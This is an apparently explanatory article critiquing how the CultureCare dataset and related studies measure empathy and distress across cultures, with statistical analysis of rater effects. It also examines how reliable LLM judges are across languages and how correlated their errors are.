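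*Judging Plans and Facets* points out that taking raw scores at face value means assuming that all judges are equally severe. People often make this assumption without realising it. Anyone who concludes from 3.27 and 2.15 that Arabic posters got kinder replies than Chinese posters has assumed that the Arabic and Chinese raters were equally severe.

Differences in strictness between groups don't affect comparisons within a group. If a Chinese rater gave one reply a 4 and another a 2, that rater's strictness affected both scores, so the 4 is still evidence of a better reply by that rater's standards.

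### Clues in the other labels

The rest of the dataset offers some hints about the gap, though they point in different directions.

A preference for the middle of the scale, which some researchers report among East Asian raters, can't explain the gap. It would pull the Chinese average up towards 3, so the raters' real opinion of the replies would be even lower than 2.15. If the raters are responsible for the gap, they must be stricter or want something different from a reply.

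Besides the usual suggestions, replies in the Arabic and Chinese groups both used a lot of self-disclosure and affirmation, yet the two groups have the highest and lowest empathy scores. This is only a hint that the raters differ, because a suggestion can be kind or curt. One Chinese poster wrote that their parents called them manipulative whenever they tried to describe their pain. The reply began, "Yes, collectivist societies tend to scoff at depression", and advised the poster to find a responsible adult to confide in. I suspect raters from most places would find this a little cold.

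Raters marked 3.9 support messages per reply in the Jewish group and 2.5 in the Arabic group, but only 1.9 in the German and Chinese groups, which also had lower empathy scores. This pattern seems to favour a real difference between the replies, but the same raters marked the messages and scored empathy. Someone who readily sees support in a sentence will mark more messages and probably also give higher scores.

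Distress scores have a similar problem. Raters marked twice as many distress passages per Jewish post as per Chinese post, even though the Chinese posts were longer. Either the Jewish posters mentioned their distress more often or their raters were quicker to notice it. Raters also scored only the passages they had marked, so a rater who notices more distress can give a post a lower average. For example, if a post contains one desperate sentence and two mild complaints, a rater who marks only the desperate sentence gives the post an average of 3, while a rater who marks all three gives scores of 3, 1 and 1, for an average of 1.7.

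### The groups differ in more than culture

Even if the whole gap came from the replies, culture might not be the cause.

Most of the German posts are in German or a mix of German and English, while nearly all of the Jewish and Chinese posts are in English. Comparing the German and Chinese averages therefore also means comparing two languages.

Liu and colleagues could extract personal details from about half the posts. Among posters whose gender was known, 80% of the Jewish group were female and 63% of the German group were male. Among those whose age was known, about half of the Arabic and Chinese posters were young adults, while the other two groups were more evenly spread across ages. If Reddit users are gentler with women, the Jewish group would get more empathetic replies for reasons unrelated to Jewish culture.

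Some posts came from cultural forums such as r/Judaism, r/china and r/egypt, and others from general ones such as r/depression. A religious community whose members recognise each other's usernames may be kinder than a large forum of strangers, regardless of culture.

Liu and colleagues don't describe checking whether the people who replied shared the poster's culture. Most of the Chinese posts came from people in English-speaking countries, and anyone on r/depression could answer them. Some of the "Chinese" replies may well be by Americans with no connection to China. In that case, the 2.15 figure partly measures how Chinese raters react to American support.

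**The raters as individuals.** Only one person rated each reply, and Liu and colleagues don't report how many people shared the work in each group. This could matter a great deal. Suppose a single person scored each group's replies, and that culture has no effect at all. In the relationship-advice experiment described earlier, differences between raters accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in scores. If the same is true here and scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of √0.30, or about 0.55. The highest and lowest of four values drawn from a bell curve are typically 2.06 standard deviations apart, so:

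expected gap between the most and least generous of four raters = 2.06 × 0.55 = 1.13

The observed gap between the highest and lowest groups is 1.12, but four raters from the same culture could differ that much just because some score more generously than others. If four raters had shared each group's replies equally, the gap expected from these individual differences would fall to about 0.56, and the observed gap would be harder to attribute to them.

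### Checking isn't the same as rating again

The second person in each culture could have helped with this last problem by scoring the replies independently. Instead, this checker saw the original labels and commented on disagreements, and the original rater then reviewed the comments. Liu and colleagues say that most comments suggested extra labels rather than pointing out inconsistencies. Checking labels this way is a sensible way to catch a distress passage that the rater missed. But a checker who would have given a reply a 4 could easily accept a 3, so a lack of objections is weak evidence that two people would have chosen the same score.

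The only agreement coefficients in the appendix are for two clinical psychologists, who later judged a sample of human and model replies on different questions. Both psychologists scored about 15 of the replies:

| | Same answer | Kappa | Same answer after merging | Kappa after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows an understanding of the person's experience | 46% | 0.11 | 93% | 0.85 |
| Conveys emotional support and warmth | 54% | 0.24 | 86% | 0.74 |

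"Merging" means counting "agree" and "strongly agree" as the same answer. The psychologists mostly agreed about whether a reply was empathetic but not about how empathetic it was. The figures are very rough because there were so few replies. But if CultureCare's own raters were similar, whether a reply got a 3 or a 4 depended a good deal on who rated it, and differences like that make up the group averages.

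*Tears or Cheers?* (2026), a test of how well language models predict emotional reactions in different cultures, used a better check. Two more native speakers of each language, who had not helped build the dataset, each independently labelled 70 multimodal items and 100 text-only items, and their labels agreed strongly with the originals. The same check on CultureCare would show whether the Chinese average depends on one strict rater, but not whether Chinese raters in general are strict, because the new raters would have grown up with the same norms.

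### Why use in-culture raters at all?

In-culture raters can understand things that outsiders miss. One Jewish poster wrote that a broken engagement is "a major embarrassment" in their community. An outsider might score replies as if this were an ordinary break-up, while someone from that community would know what it could mean for the poster's family and future. One Arabic poster complained that people in Muslim households dismiss your feelings and tell you to read the Quran. A rater who had often heard this advice could better judge whether a reply that mentions faith would comfort the poster or sound just as dismissive.

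Asking outsiders to imagine themselves in the poster's place may not work well. In a pilot for *EMPA* (2026), a test of whether a model's empathy suits a particular person, raters played unfamiliar personas, such as an elite climber or someone with a rare disease. They disagreed a lot, and the researchers concluded that the ratings had turned into "stereotype-driven role-play". Someone from Munich who tries to react like a Chinese daughter might also fall back on stereotypes, although the pilot had only a few raters and didn't study culture.

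Some direct evidence also suggests that insiders read distress differently from outsiders. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) had 321 people judge Reddit posts from six communities, including veterans, mothers and non-binary people. Raters who belonged to a post's community were more likely than outsiders to agree with the community's overall judgement of distress, but the effect was small (odds ratio 1.18). If outsiders agreed with the community 70% of the time, insiders would agree about 73% of the time.

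Some of the difference may also come from information rather than from belonging to the community, because insiders knew which forum a post came from and outsiders didn't. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge this and call the difference an effect of reading in context, not purely of identity. The study also used the community's own judgement as the standard, which could include a shared blind spot. For example, veterans might all consider a certain amount of misery normal.

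There are good reasons to have Chinese raters score replies to Chinese posters, because they know the culture. But if only Chinese raters score those replies, it is a mistake to compare their average with the average another group gives to replies to its own posters. Having each group also score some of the replies to the other's posters would supply the missing ratings and keep the benefit of the insiders' knowledge.

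### Choosing between model replies

Liu and colleagues also used in-culture evaluators to compare replies by language models, and this part of the study avoids some of the difficulties. They had three small models answer the posts using five strategies:

- replying as an ordinary Reddit user
- replying as a Reddit user from the poster's culture
- following guidelines adapted from a questionnaire on cross-cultural counselling
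- using the raters' labels for distress and cultural references in the post
- combining the last three

Two evaluators per culture compared the replies to 30 posts for each model and picked the best for emotional support and for cultural awareness. Picking the best reply removes differences in how generously evaluators score. Most of the winning strategies included the labels. An earlier version of the paper reports that the human reply came last or second to last for emotional support in 10 of the 12 combinations of culture and model, which could reflect the evaluators' taste but not their strictness.

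To compare the three models, Liu and colleagues recruited three evaluators per culture, took a majority vote on 20 posts, and brought in another evaluator to break ties. Ties occurred in 13.33% of judgements about emotional support and 5% of those about cultural awareness. Liu and colleagues conclude that cultural awareness is less subjective than emotional support.

The tie rates are only limited evidence that evaluators agreed. Three evaluators choosing among three models can tie only if each picks a different one. If they chose at random, this would happen 6 times in 27, or 22% of the time. The 13% tie rate for emotional support is not very far below that. A majority vote also does not show whether all three evaluators agreed or only two did.

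The difference between the two rates is weak evidence too. With 20 posts in each of four cultures, it is about 11 ties against 4, which could be chance. Even if the difference is real, cultural awareness may just be easier to spot. The instructions included "As someone from a similar cultural background" in a good example, and evaluators can look for phrases like that without thinking hard about whether the reply would help.

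The study's LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored the model replies as well. Liu and colleagues compared its ranking of the five strategies with the evaluators' ranking using Kendall's τ (tau). Five strategies make ten pairs, and if there are no ties:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / 10

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means that half the pairs match, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other. Here are the results for each model, in the order Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

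| | Emotional support | Average | Cultural awareness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.80, 1.00, 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20, 1.00, 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chinese | 0.60, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.00 | 0.47 |
| German | 0.20, 0.00, 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20, −0.40, −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Jewish | 0.60, −0.32, 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.00, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.27 |

Liu and colleagues describe the correlations for emotional support as moderate to strong, except for the German group and Qwen's replies to Jewish posters. But rankings of five items often agree by chance. A random ranking would reach a τ of 0.60 or more about 12% of the time, because 14 of the 120 possible orders do. The Arabic results are more convincing because all three correlations are fairly high, though the evaluators may have been the same two people each time.

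Each group's evaluators saw only their own group's posts, so here too the effect of the text can't be separated from the effect of the rater. The LLM judge's lower agreement with the German evaluators could mean that it is better at judging support by Arabic norms than by German ones, though that would be surprising, since models have seen far more German text than most other languages. The judge may instead have trouble with German posts, or the German evaluators may have had unusual preferences. Liu and colleagues don't report how well the two evaluators in each culture agreed with each other. If the two Germans ranked the strategies in very different orders, no judge could have agreed closely with both.

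The finding that no model was best for everyone is ambiguous in the same way. For emotional support, Arabic and German evaluators preferred Aya, while Chinese and Jewish evaluators preferred Llama. Llama may be better at answering Jewish posters, or the three Jewish evaluators may like how Llama writes and would also have preferred its replies when the posters were German.

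## What happens when different groups rate the same text?

If an Arabic rater gives a reply a 4 and a Chinese rater gives the same reply a 2, the difference can't come from the reply. Studies that show the same text to several groups therefore avoid the main problem with CultureCare's averages. But a difference between groups doesn't show which group is right. If German raters score a widower's distress as high and American raters score it as low, researchers would have to ask the widower which group read him more accurately, and few have asked the writers of the texts they study.

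### Do people who resemble the author read them better?

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately people identify a writer's emotions, using the writer's own labels as the answer key. In the study, 123 social media users in the United States submitted posts from the past year and marked every emotion that each post expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then tried to identify the writer's emotions in each of the 729 posts. Three matched the writer in age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these.

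Neither group did well. Agreement with the authors ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. After a majority vote within each group of three, the average F1 score across emotions was 0.32 for the matched raters and 0.28 for the others.

The gap looks much larger when each group's ratings are combined by majority vote. For the median post, the matched raters' vote had an F1 of 0.29 and the other raters' vote had an F1 of 0. But a majority vote is harsh when there are 28 options. Suppose an author marks sadness and disappointment. One rater chooses sadness, another disappointment and a third grief. No emotion gets two votes, so the group scores 0 for that post, although two of the three raters were partly right. Raters who think alike will avoid this more often, whether or not they understand the author any better. When Li and colleagues scored each rater separately, the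 average F1 was 0.30 for matched raters and 0.28 for the others. Matched raters found slightly more of the emotions that authors had marked (39% against 35%), but they weren't reliably more accurate about the emotions they named.

Some of the authors' labels would have been hard for anybody to guess. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and marked love, excitement and optimism. Others marked emotional-sounding posts as "neutral". Raters did best when the author used explicit words such as "happy" or "thank you", which can be understood without special knowledge of the author.

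The study tests demographic similarity within one country, which is a weak proxy for culture. Two white American women in their twenties count as matched even if one grew up in a Mormon family in Utah and the other in a Russian-speaking family in Brooklyn. "Asian" covers people whose families came from Korea or India. Each subgroup also had too few people to tell whether age, gender or race mattered most. The small gap is therefore little evidence of what a rater from Munich would miss in a post from Cairo.

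A majority vote of five LLMs beat both groups of human raters overall, with an F1 of 0.40, but matched raters did about as well as the LLMs or better on sadness and grief. This suggests that matched raters may be most useful for the emotions closest to distress.

### Raters who speak the writer's dialect

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) studied African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Twelve people shared the labelling of 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of AAVE. They marked each of seven emotions as absent, slightly present or strongly present. Three were African Americans who spoke AAVE, and the other nine didn't speak it. Nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets what they felt, so the study can show a difference between the groups but not which group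 was more accurate.

The AAVE speakers marked more emotion of almost every kind. They also marked more emotion in tweets with little or no AAVE, where knowing the dialect gave them no advantage, so they may have been readier to mark emotions rather than better at noticing feelings that outsiders missed.

With only three raters in one group, the difference between groups could easily come from the raters' personalities. If differences between raters account for about 30% of the variation in scores, as in the relationship-advice experiment, the average of three raters would typically differ from the average of nine by √(0.30 × (1/3 + 1/9)), or 0.37 standard deviations, even if group membership made no difference. Dorn and colleagues report statistically significant differences for sadness, anger, fear and disgust, but their test counts each label separately and doesn't allow for one unusually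 responsive rater.

Disgust is more informative. The AAVE speakers marked less disgust than the outsiders did in tweets with many AAVE features but more in the other tweets, which a general readiness to mark emotions can't explain.

The n-word also influenced outsiders' labels more than insiders' (an average coefficient of 0.29 against 0.17). People who use a word among friends have more practice at telling when it is friendly. Dorn and colleagues also mention "You're a fool", which is often banter between African Americans but may strike a white reader as an insult.

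The choice of raters then affects conclusions about how accurate software is. For tweets with many AAVE features, the researchers used only the AAVE speakers' labels as the answer key. For the other tweets, they used all the raters' labels. SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the AAVE-heavy tweets that had none, compared with 25% of the other tweets that had none. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the answer keys differed. But the AAVE speakers marked more anger than the outsiders did, which should have left fewer tweets that SpanEmo could wrongly label as angry, so the different keys probably don't explain the higher rate.

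### The same events in six countries

In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared raters from the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico. They wrote 400 questions, such as "How would you feel if someone wears black to a wedding?", and translated them for the raters. At least five people in each country answered each question with joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the majority answer became the country's label.

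| Event | US | UAE | Germany | Ethiopia | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You didn't tip the waiter | Guilt | Neutral | Neutral | Guilt | Guilt | Guilt |
| Your parents arranged a marriage for you without your input | Anger | Anger | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Someone wears black to a wedding | Sadness | Neutral | Neutral | Anger | Neutral | Neutral |
| You have a place at medical school | Joy | Joy | Neutral | Joy | Joy | Joy |

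Any two countries' labels matched on 29% to 55% of the events. Germany and the UAE were one of the pairs that reached 55%, but even this is close to what chance would produce. The German label was neutral for 87% of the events and the Emirati label for 58%. If the two sets of labels were independent, both would be neutral for 0.87 × 0.58, or about 50%, of the events. The pair's kappa is therefore at most about 0.09.

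The last row of the table is a reason not to read that as a huge cultural difference. Germans are presumably happy to get into medical school, so the German raters may have reserved emotion words for stronger feelings, or some of them may have clicked "neutral" without much thought. A second panel of Germans would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the particular people who answered.

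Belay and colleagues also asked people how they themselves would feel, so the answers can't be checked against what an author felt. Someone in Munich who feels neutral about arranged marriage could still recognise anger in a post by a woman in Dubai whose parents had arranged hers. The results show that people in different countries react differently to events, which is a reason to expect misunderstandings, but the study didn't measure them.

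The researchers also looked for events that would provoke different reactions, so the events weren't a random sample. *Tears or Cheers?* goes further by using LLMs to predict the emotional reaction to each scenario in seven languages and dropping the scenarios with the same prediction in all seven. Native speakers then labelled the rest. One example is a scene with white lanterns, which suggests mourning in East Asia but might seem tranquil or festive elsewhere. Such a collection is useful for testing whether a model knows about cultural differences, but it can't show how often readers from different cultures would disagree about an ordinary post.

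### Two sisters, two friends and four colleagues

*Can Machines Resonate with Humans?* (Manzoor, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the study most closely related to empathy. Raters read two personal stories and scored, from 1 to 4, how much the narrators would empathise with each other. They also scored how similar the stories were in their events, emotions and morals. For example, stories about a student who hid failed exams and a man who hid the loss of his job might score low for events but high for empathy.

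Eight people rated ten pairs of English stories. Six were native Urdu speakers (two sisters from Pakistan and four colleagues), and the other two were Chinese friends. The table shows the average correlation between raters in each group. The first three columns are for short summaries of the stories.

| | Events | Emotions | Empathy | Empathy, full stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sisters | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
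| Two friends | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.15 | −0.24 |
| Four colleagues | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| All eight raters | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.02 |

Manzoor and colleagues conclude that people with closer relationships agree more, particularly about subtle things such as empathy. For empathy, only the sisters' scores support that conclusion. The friends agreed about empathy no better than the eight raters as a whole, and the friends' scores on the full stories tended to go in opposite directions.

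Shared culture alone can't explain the sisters' agreement, because the colleagues shared their native language and hardly agreed. A more personal explanation seems more likely. Sisters have usually heard the same family stories and the same opinions about who deserves sympathy, and they may have picked up the same habits of judging people. They might also talk between ratings about the stories they are rating.

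The difference between the correlations of 0.77 and 0.15 could also be due to chance. With only ten pairs of stories, their 95% confidence intervals overlap a good deal, running from about 0.27 to 0.94 for the first and from about −0.53 to 0.71 for the second, which is the friends' correlation. To separate the effect of culture from that of family, researchers would need many pairs of siblings, friends and strangers in each of several countries, all working alone.

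None of the eight raters had grown up in a Western country, so the researchers then tried to remove the cultural mismatch by having GPT-4o write 300 pairs of stories in Urdu, using the Roman alphabet as many people do online. Four native speakers rated the pairs. Their empathy scores had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for the colleagues' scores on the English summaries.

This might mean that people agree more about stories from their own culture. But the Urdu stories also differed in other ways. GPT-4o had instructions to produce pairs with a range of similarity, and raters agree more easily when some pairs are obviously alike and others obviously aren't. Ratings from people of another culture would have helped to separate these explanations, but the Urdu stories had none.

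The paper's abstract describes disagreement about empathy as apparently "independent of cultural background", which is hard to reconcile with its closing section, which describes the Urdu ratings as exposing a cultural impact. *LLMs and the language of empathy* (2024), an article from MBZUAI, the university where most of the researchers work, adds that the Urdu raters who knew each other gave similar scores. For the Urdu stories, the paper gives only an average for all four raters, so its results can't confirm this.

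### The in-group advantage

Psychologists have much more evidence about faces and voices than about text. In a typical experiment, people look at a photograph of someone posing an emotion and choose the emotion from a list. This tests accuracy, but the correct answer is the emotion the person was asked to show, which they may not have felt.

Elfenbein and Ambady combined the results of many such experiments in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002). People recognised emotions in other cultures better than chance, but they did better when they shared a nationality, ethnic group or region with the person expressing the emotion. This in-group advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other, and members of majority groups were worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging them. Both results suggest that people learn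 to read a group through exposure. If so, an out-of-culture rater who has lived in Cairo for ten years may do better than one who has never been there.

David Matsumoto disputed the whole finding in the same issue of the journal. As Matsumoto (2002), in *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage in Judging Emotions*, points out, 66 of the 97 studies showed several groups a single set of expressions, and only 21 had each group judge both its own members and the others. His own data show why this matters. These are the percentages of raters who recognised sadness in photographs of Caucasian and Japanese people:

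| | American raters | Japanese raters |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian faces | 91% | 78% |
| Japanese faces | 95% | 74% |

A researcher who had only the first row would see Americans doing better with faces from their own country and might call it an in-group advantage. The second row shows that they did even better with Japanese faces. To measure the in-group advantage itself, take how much better each group does with its own faces than with the other group's, and average the two:

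in-group advantage = ((91 − 95) + (74 − 78)) / 2 = −4 points

Averaged over all seven emotions in his data, the same calculation gives about −1.5 points. Americans were better at this task for most of the emotions, regardless of who was in the picture.

Elfenbein and Ambady's average advantage of 9.3 percentage points fell to 3.0 when Matsumoto kept only the samples in which each group judged both groups. He calls this negligible, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 9, so the data are compatible with no advantage and with one nearly as large as the original estimate. He also shows that other measures of the advantage shrink when he leaves out the few studies with the largest effects, but almost any average would shrink if treated this way.

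Most of those few studies used voices, and he accepts that the advantage may be real for voices. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, a later meta-analysis (2020) of 37 voice studies with listeners from 44 cultures, supports this. It found that people recognized emotions more accurately in voices from their own culture.

### Should the expressions be identical?

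Matsumoto's second requirement, which is harder to apply to text, is that the expressions from each culture be physically the same. Otherwise, Japanese faces might be harder to read just because the particular people photographed made weaker expressions. He and Paul Ekman took about 5,000 photographs to get 56 in which everyone showing the same emotion moved the same facial muscles by the same amount.

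People in different cultures may naturally express sadness slightly differently. If so, making the faces identical removes the differences an insider would recognise. Matsumoto acknowledges this possibility in a footnote and says nobody had tested it properly.

If researchers showed raters the same sentence, such as "I feel sad and hopeless", and attributed it to either a Korean or an American writer, they would lose culturally specific expressions, such as a Korean writer's mention of a lump in the chest. Natural posts are therefore a fairer test of what in-culture raters contribute, as long as both groups rate the posts from both cultures. Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues used this kind of design for faces in *Cross-Cultural Patterns in Emotion Recognition*, with American, Indian and Japanese raters judging people from all three countries. It lets researchers separate a group's general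 skill from any advantage with faces from a particular country.

The in-group advantage may also depend on how clear the expression is. Matsumoto suggests that it disappears when an emotion is obvious to everyone or unreadable to everyone, and is largest somewhere in between. For example, readers need no cultural knowledge to recognize the grief in "My daughter died on Tuesday," but they might need quite a lot to recognize it in "It's been a bit difficult since the funeral."

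### How strong does the emotion look?

Naming an emotion is a different task from scoring its strength, which is what a distress scale requires. Matsumoto and Ekman (1989), in *American-Japanese Cultural Differences in Intensity Ratings of Facial Expressions of Emotion*, had 124 students in Berkeley and 110 in Osaka rate photographs of Caucasian and Japanese people from 0 (absent) to 8 (strong). The study looks for a difference between the groups, since there is no correct score for how sad a posed face looks. These are the average ratings of the emotion that each person was posing, with men's and women's faces combined:

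| | Caucasian faces: American raters | Caucasian faces: Japanese raters | Japanese faces: American raters | Japanese faces: Japanese raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Disgust | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Happiness | 6.3 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Sadness | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Surprise | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

Americans saw stronger anger, happiness, sadness and surprise than Japanese students did, whoever was in the photograph. Ratings of disgust did not differ consistently. Matsumoto and Ekman left fear out because only 31% of the Japanese students rated the fearful faces highest for fear, while half rated them highest for surprise.

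An earlier study that used only Caucasian faces had found lower ratings in Japan, possibly because people are cautious or polite about foreigners. If so, Japanese students should have rated Japanese faces higher than Caucasian ones, but they didn't do so consistently, and for sadness they rated Japanese faces lower. Another possible explanation was that the Japanese words for the emotions imply stronger feelings than the English ones. But the differences remained when the students rated the overall strength of each expression without any emotion words.

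Matsumoto and Ekman conclude that people learn rules for perceiving emotion as well as for showing it. A person who grows up learning to tone down their anger may also learn to see less anger in others.

Response style doesn't explain the differences between American and Japanese ratings well. A preference for the middle of the scale could explain why Japanese raters gave a 5.7 where Americans gave a 6.6, but not why they gave a 3.4 where Americans gave a 4.7, because 3.4 is below the midpoint of 4. A general reluctance to give high scores would have lowered the ratings of disgust too.

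Suppose each group had rated only its own faces, as in CultureCare's design. For sadness, Americans would have averaged 4.66 and Japanese students 3.41, a gap of 1.25 points. All four averages together make it possible to divide that gap:

difference between raters = ((4.66 − 3.99) + (4.73 − 3.41)) / 2 = 1.00

difference between faces = ((4.66 − 4.73) + (3.99 − 3.41)) / 2 = 0.25

About four-fifths of the gap comes from the raters.

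Yrizarry, Matsumoto and Wilson-Cohn (1998) later reanalysed the same ratings in *American-Japanese Differences in Multiscalar Intensity Ratings of Universal Facial Expressions of Emotion* and found that students in both countries saw several emotions in each face. The original analysis had used only the score for the intended emotion, so it left out the other emotions people saw.

Japanese raters may also find a photograph of a face less informative on its own. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cultural Lens on Facial Behavior in Emotions* describes a pilot study in which Japanese participants, unlike Americans, found it hard to link an isolated face to a particular emotion. The researchers suspected that Japanese people judge a face in its context. Low ratings could therefore partly reflect uncertainty, but probably not about which emotion the face showed, because Matsumoto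 and Ekman got the same results when they counted only the students who had given the intended emotion the highest score.

The most important qualification for distress ratings is that the gap may depend on what raters are asked. In later research, Americans gave higher ratings for how strong an expression looked, but not for what they presumed the person felt. CultureCare's distress anchors also describe expression, so asking how the writer is probably coping might produce a smaller gap.

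### The direct test is missing

None of these studies had people from two cultures score the empathy of the same replies to someone in distress. The outside scoring that Liu and colleagues plan for CultureCare would do this. For empathy, the closest existing evidence is probably the comparison of Chinese and American ratings of comforting messages, though it didn't use an empathy scale on replies to real posts. For distress, the closest is the study by Aquilina and colleagues, which compared insiders with outsiders but not one culture with another.

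The face ratings give a rough idea of how much raters might differ. The 1.00-point difference for sadness is an eighth of the 0-to-8 scale. An eighth of a 1-to-5 scale is half a point, a little under half of the 1.12-point gap between CultureCare's Arabic and Chinese averages. Photographs of Japanese and American students' faces are very different from Reddit replies, so Arabic and Chinese raters might differ by much more or much less. But a half-point difference would be enough to move a typical reply from 3 to 3.5 with no change to its text.

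## Can language models judge empathy across cultures?

The evidence is limited and mixed. An LLM judge is cheap, applies the same instructions to every reply and, on English conversations, can agree with experts almost as well as the experts agree with each other. In one study, a judge's scores followed those of Korean raters fairly well. In another, a panel of three judges barely agreed with a Ukrainian rater.

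Lee and colleagues give an example of how a judge can misread empathy. Someone mentions that it's their birthday, and a friend asks, "Did you have seaweed soup this morning?" Koreans traditionally eat this soup on birthdays, so the question is warm. A judge that expected something like "I hope you get lots of gifts!" might score it as an irrelevant question about breakfast.

### Whose norms does a judge apply?

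When a scale's anchors are open to interpretation, people rely on the norms they grew up with. A language model can rely only on its training data, which is often mostly English. For example, more than 95% of Llama 3's pre-training data is in English.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares models' answers to questionnaires about morals and values with those of American and Chinese participants. The models' answers were closer to the Americans'. This tendency was weaker when the questions were in Chinese, when the model was told in the prompt that it was from China, or when a Chinese company had made the model.

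Models show some sign of the same tendency when they act as judges. *Jury Duty* (2026) compared image ratings from models and from people of several cultures, and found that the models' average rating matched the American one. This is weak evidence that the models and the Americans liked the same things, because averages can match just because two groups are equally generous. A simple Western bias also doesn't fit the results of CultureCare, where the LLM judge's rankings were closer to the Arabic evaluators' rankings than to the German evaluators'.

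An LLM judge may also be worse at some languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that LLM judges are better at comparing texts in European languages than in African ones, and that the difference is larger for subjects related to culture. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that knowing a language and knowing a culture can be separate abilities. It cites Watts et al. (2024), who found that LLM judges agreed less with people about responses that involved cultural nuances.

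### When several judges agree

Combining ratings from several companies' models can correct one model's errors only if the models make different mistakes. If one model misjudges what is polite in Korea, for example, the other models' ratings may offset the error. But the models' training data overlaps, so they could all apply the same standard for a comforting reply.

Statisticians can estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

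effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is equivalent to k independent judges if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), and to a single judge if they all make exactly the same errors (ρ = 1).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 people was the answer key. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

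Newer models are more accurate, but their errors aren't more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two replies. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Across all six leading models in the study, judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did (0.42 against 0.40).

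Hossain and colleagues list shared pre-training data as a possible reason that judges make similar errors, but their experiment doesn't identify the cause. They tested one alternative explanation, that training on people's preferences makes judges alike. The errors of three smaller models became slightly less similar after this training, so it doesn't seem to explain the similarity alone.

Neither study concerns empathy or culture, so the correlation for cross-cultural ratings could be higher or lower. The method also can't detect a bias that the judges share with the people who wrote the answer key, because it counts a judgement as an error only if it differs from the key.

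### English and Ukrainian replies

*SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026) compared an LLM panel with a native speaker of Ukrainian. GPT-4o wrote 500 messages as if from people in a crisis, 100 each about stress, panic, loneliness, internal displacement and tension. Each message had an English and a Ukrainian version, mostly produced by machine translation. DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answered every message in both languages, giving 3,000 replies.

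GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then scored the replies from 1 to 5 for empathy, for how natural the language was, and for contextual and cultural grounding. The grounding score reflects whether a reply takes the user's language and cultural background into account. One native Ukrainian speaker with advanced English scored 300 of the replies on the same scales.

| | Correlation between panel and human | Average size of the difference | Average bias of the panel |
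|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.198 | 0.72 | +0.28 |
| Naturalness | 0.149 | 0.81 | +0.51 |
| Cultural grounding | −0.095 | 0.89 | −0.11 |

A positive bias means the panel gave higher scores than the human. The first two correlations are weak but probably not due to chance, and the third is not reliably different from zero.

The small bias for cultural grounding is misleading. Chorna also gives average scores for each model in each language, and averaging these over the three models shows two large errors that nearly cancel out:

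| | Human | Panel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, English | 3.43 | 3.56 | +0.14 |
| Empathy, Ukrainian | 2.95 | 3.45 | +0.49 |
| Naturalness, English | 3.64 | 3.69 | +0.05 |
| Naturalness, Ukrainian | 2.77 | 3.82 | +1.06 |
| Cultural grounding, English | 3.50 | 2.70 | −0.80 |
| Cultural grounding, Ukrainian | 2.80 | 3.42 | +0.62 |

The panel's naturalness scores were close to the human's for English but more than a point too high for Ukrainian. The panel even rated the Ukrainian replies as slightly more natural than the English ones. It gave Llama's Ukrainian 3.58, while the native speaker gave it 2.16. Chorna describes Llama's Ukrainian replies as too formal and full of clichés and translated phrases, which a native speaker would notice at once.

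The panel of LLM judges and the human may have understood the question about cultural grounding differently. The judges may have taken a reply in Ukrainian as a sign that it considered the user's background, and marked down English replies because they contained nothing Ukrainian. The human may have thought an ordinary English reply suited an English message.

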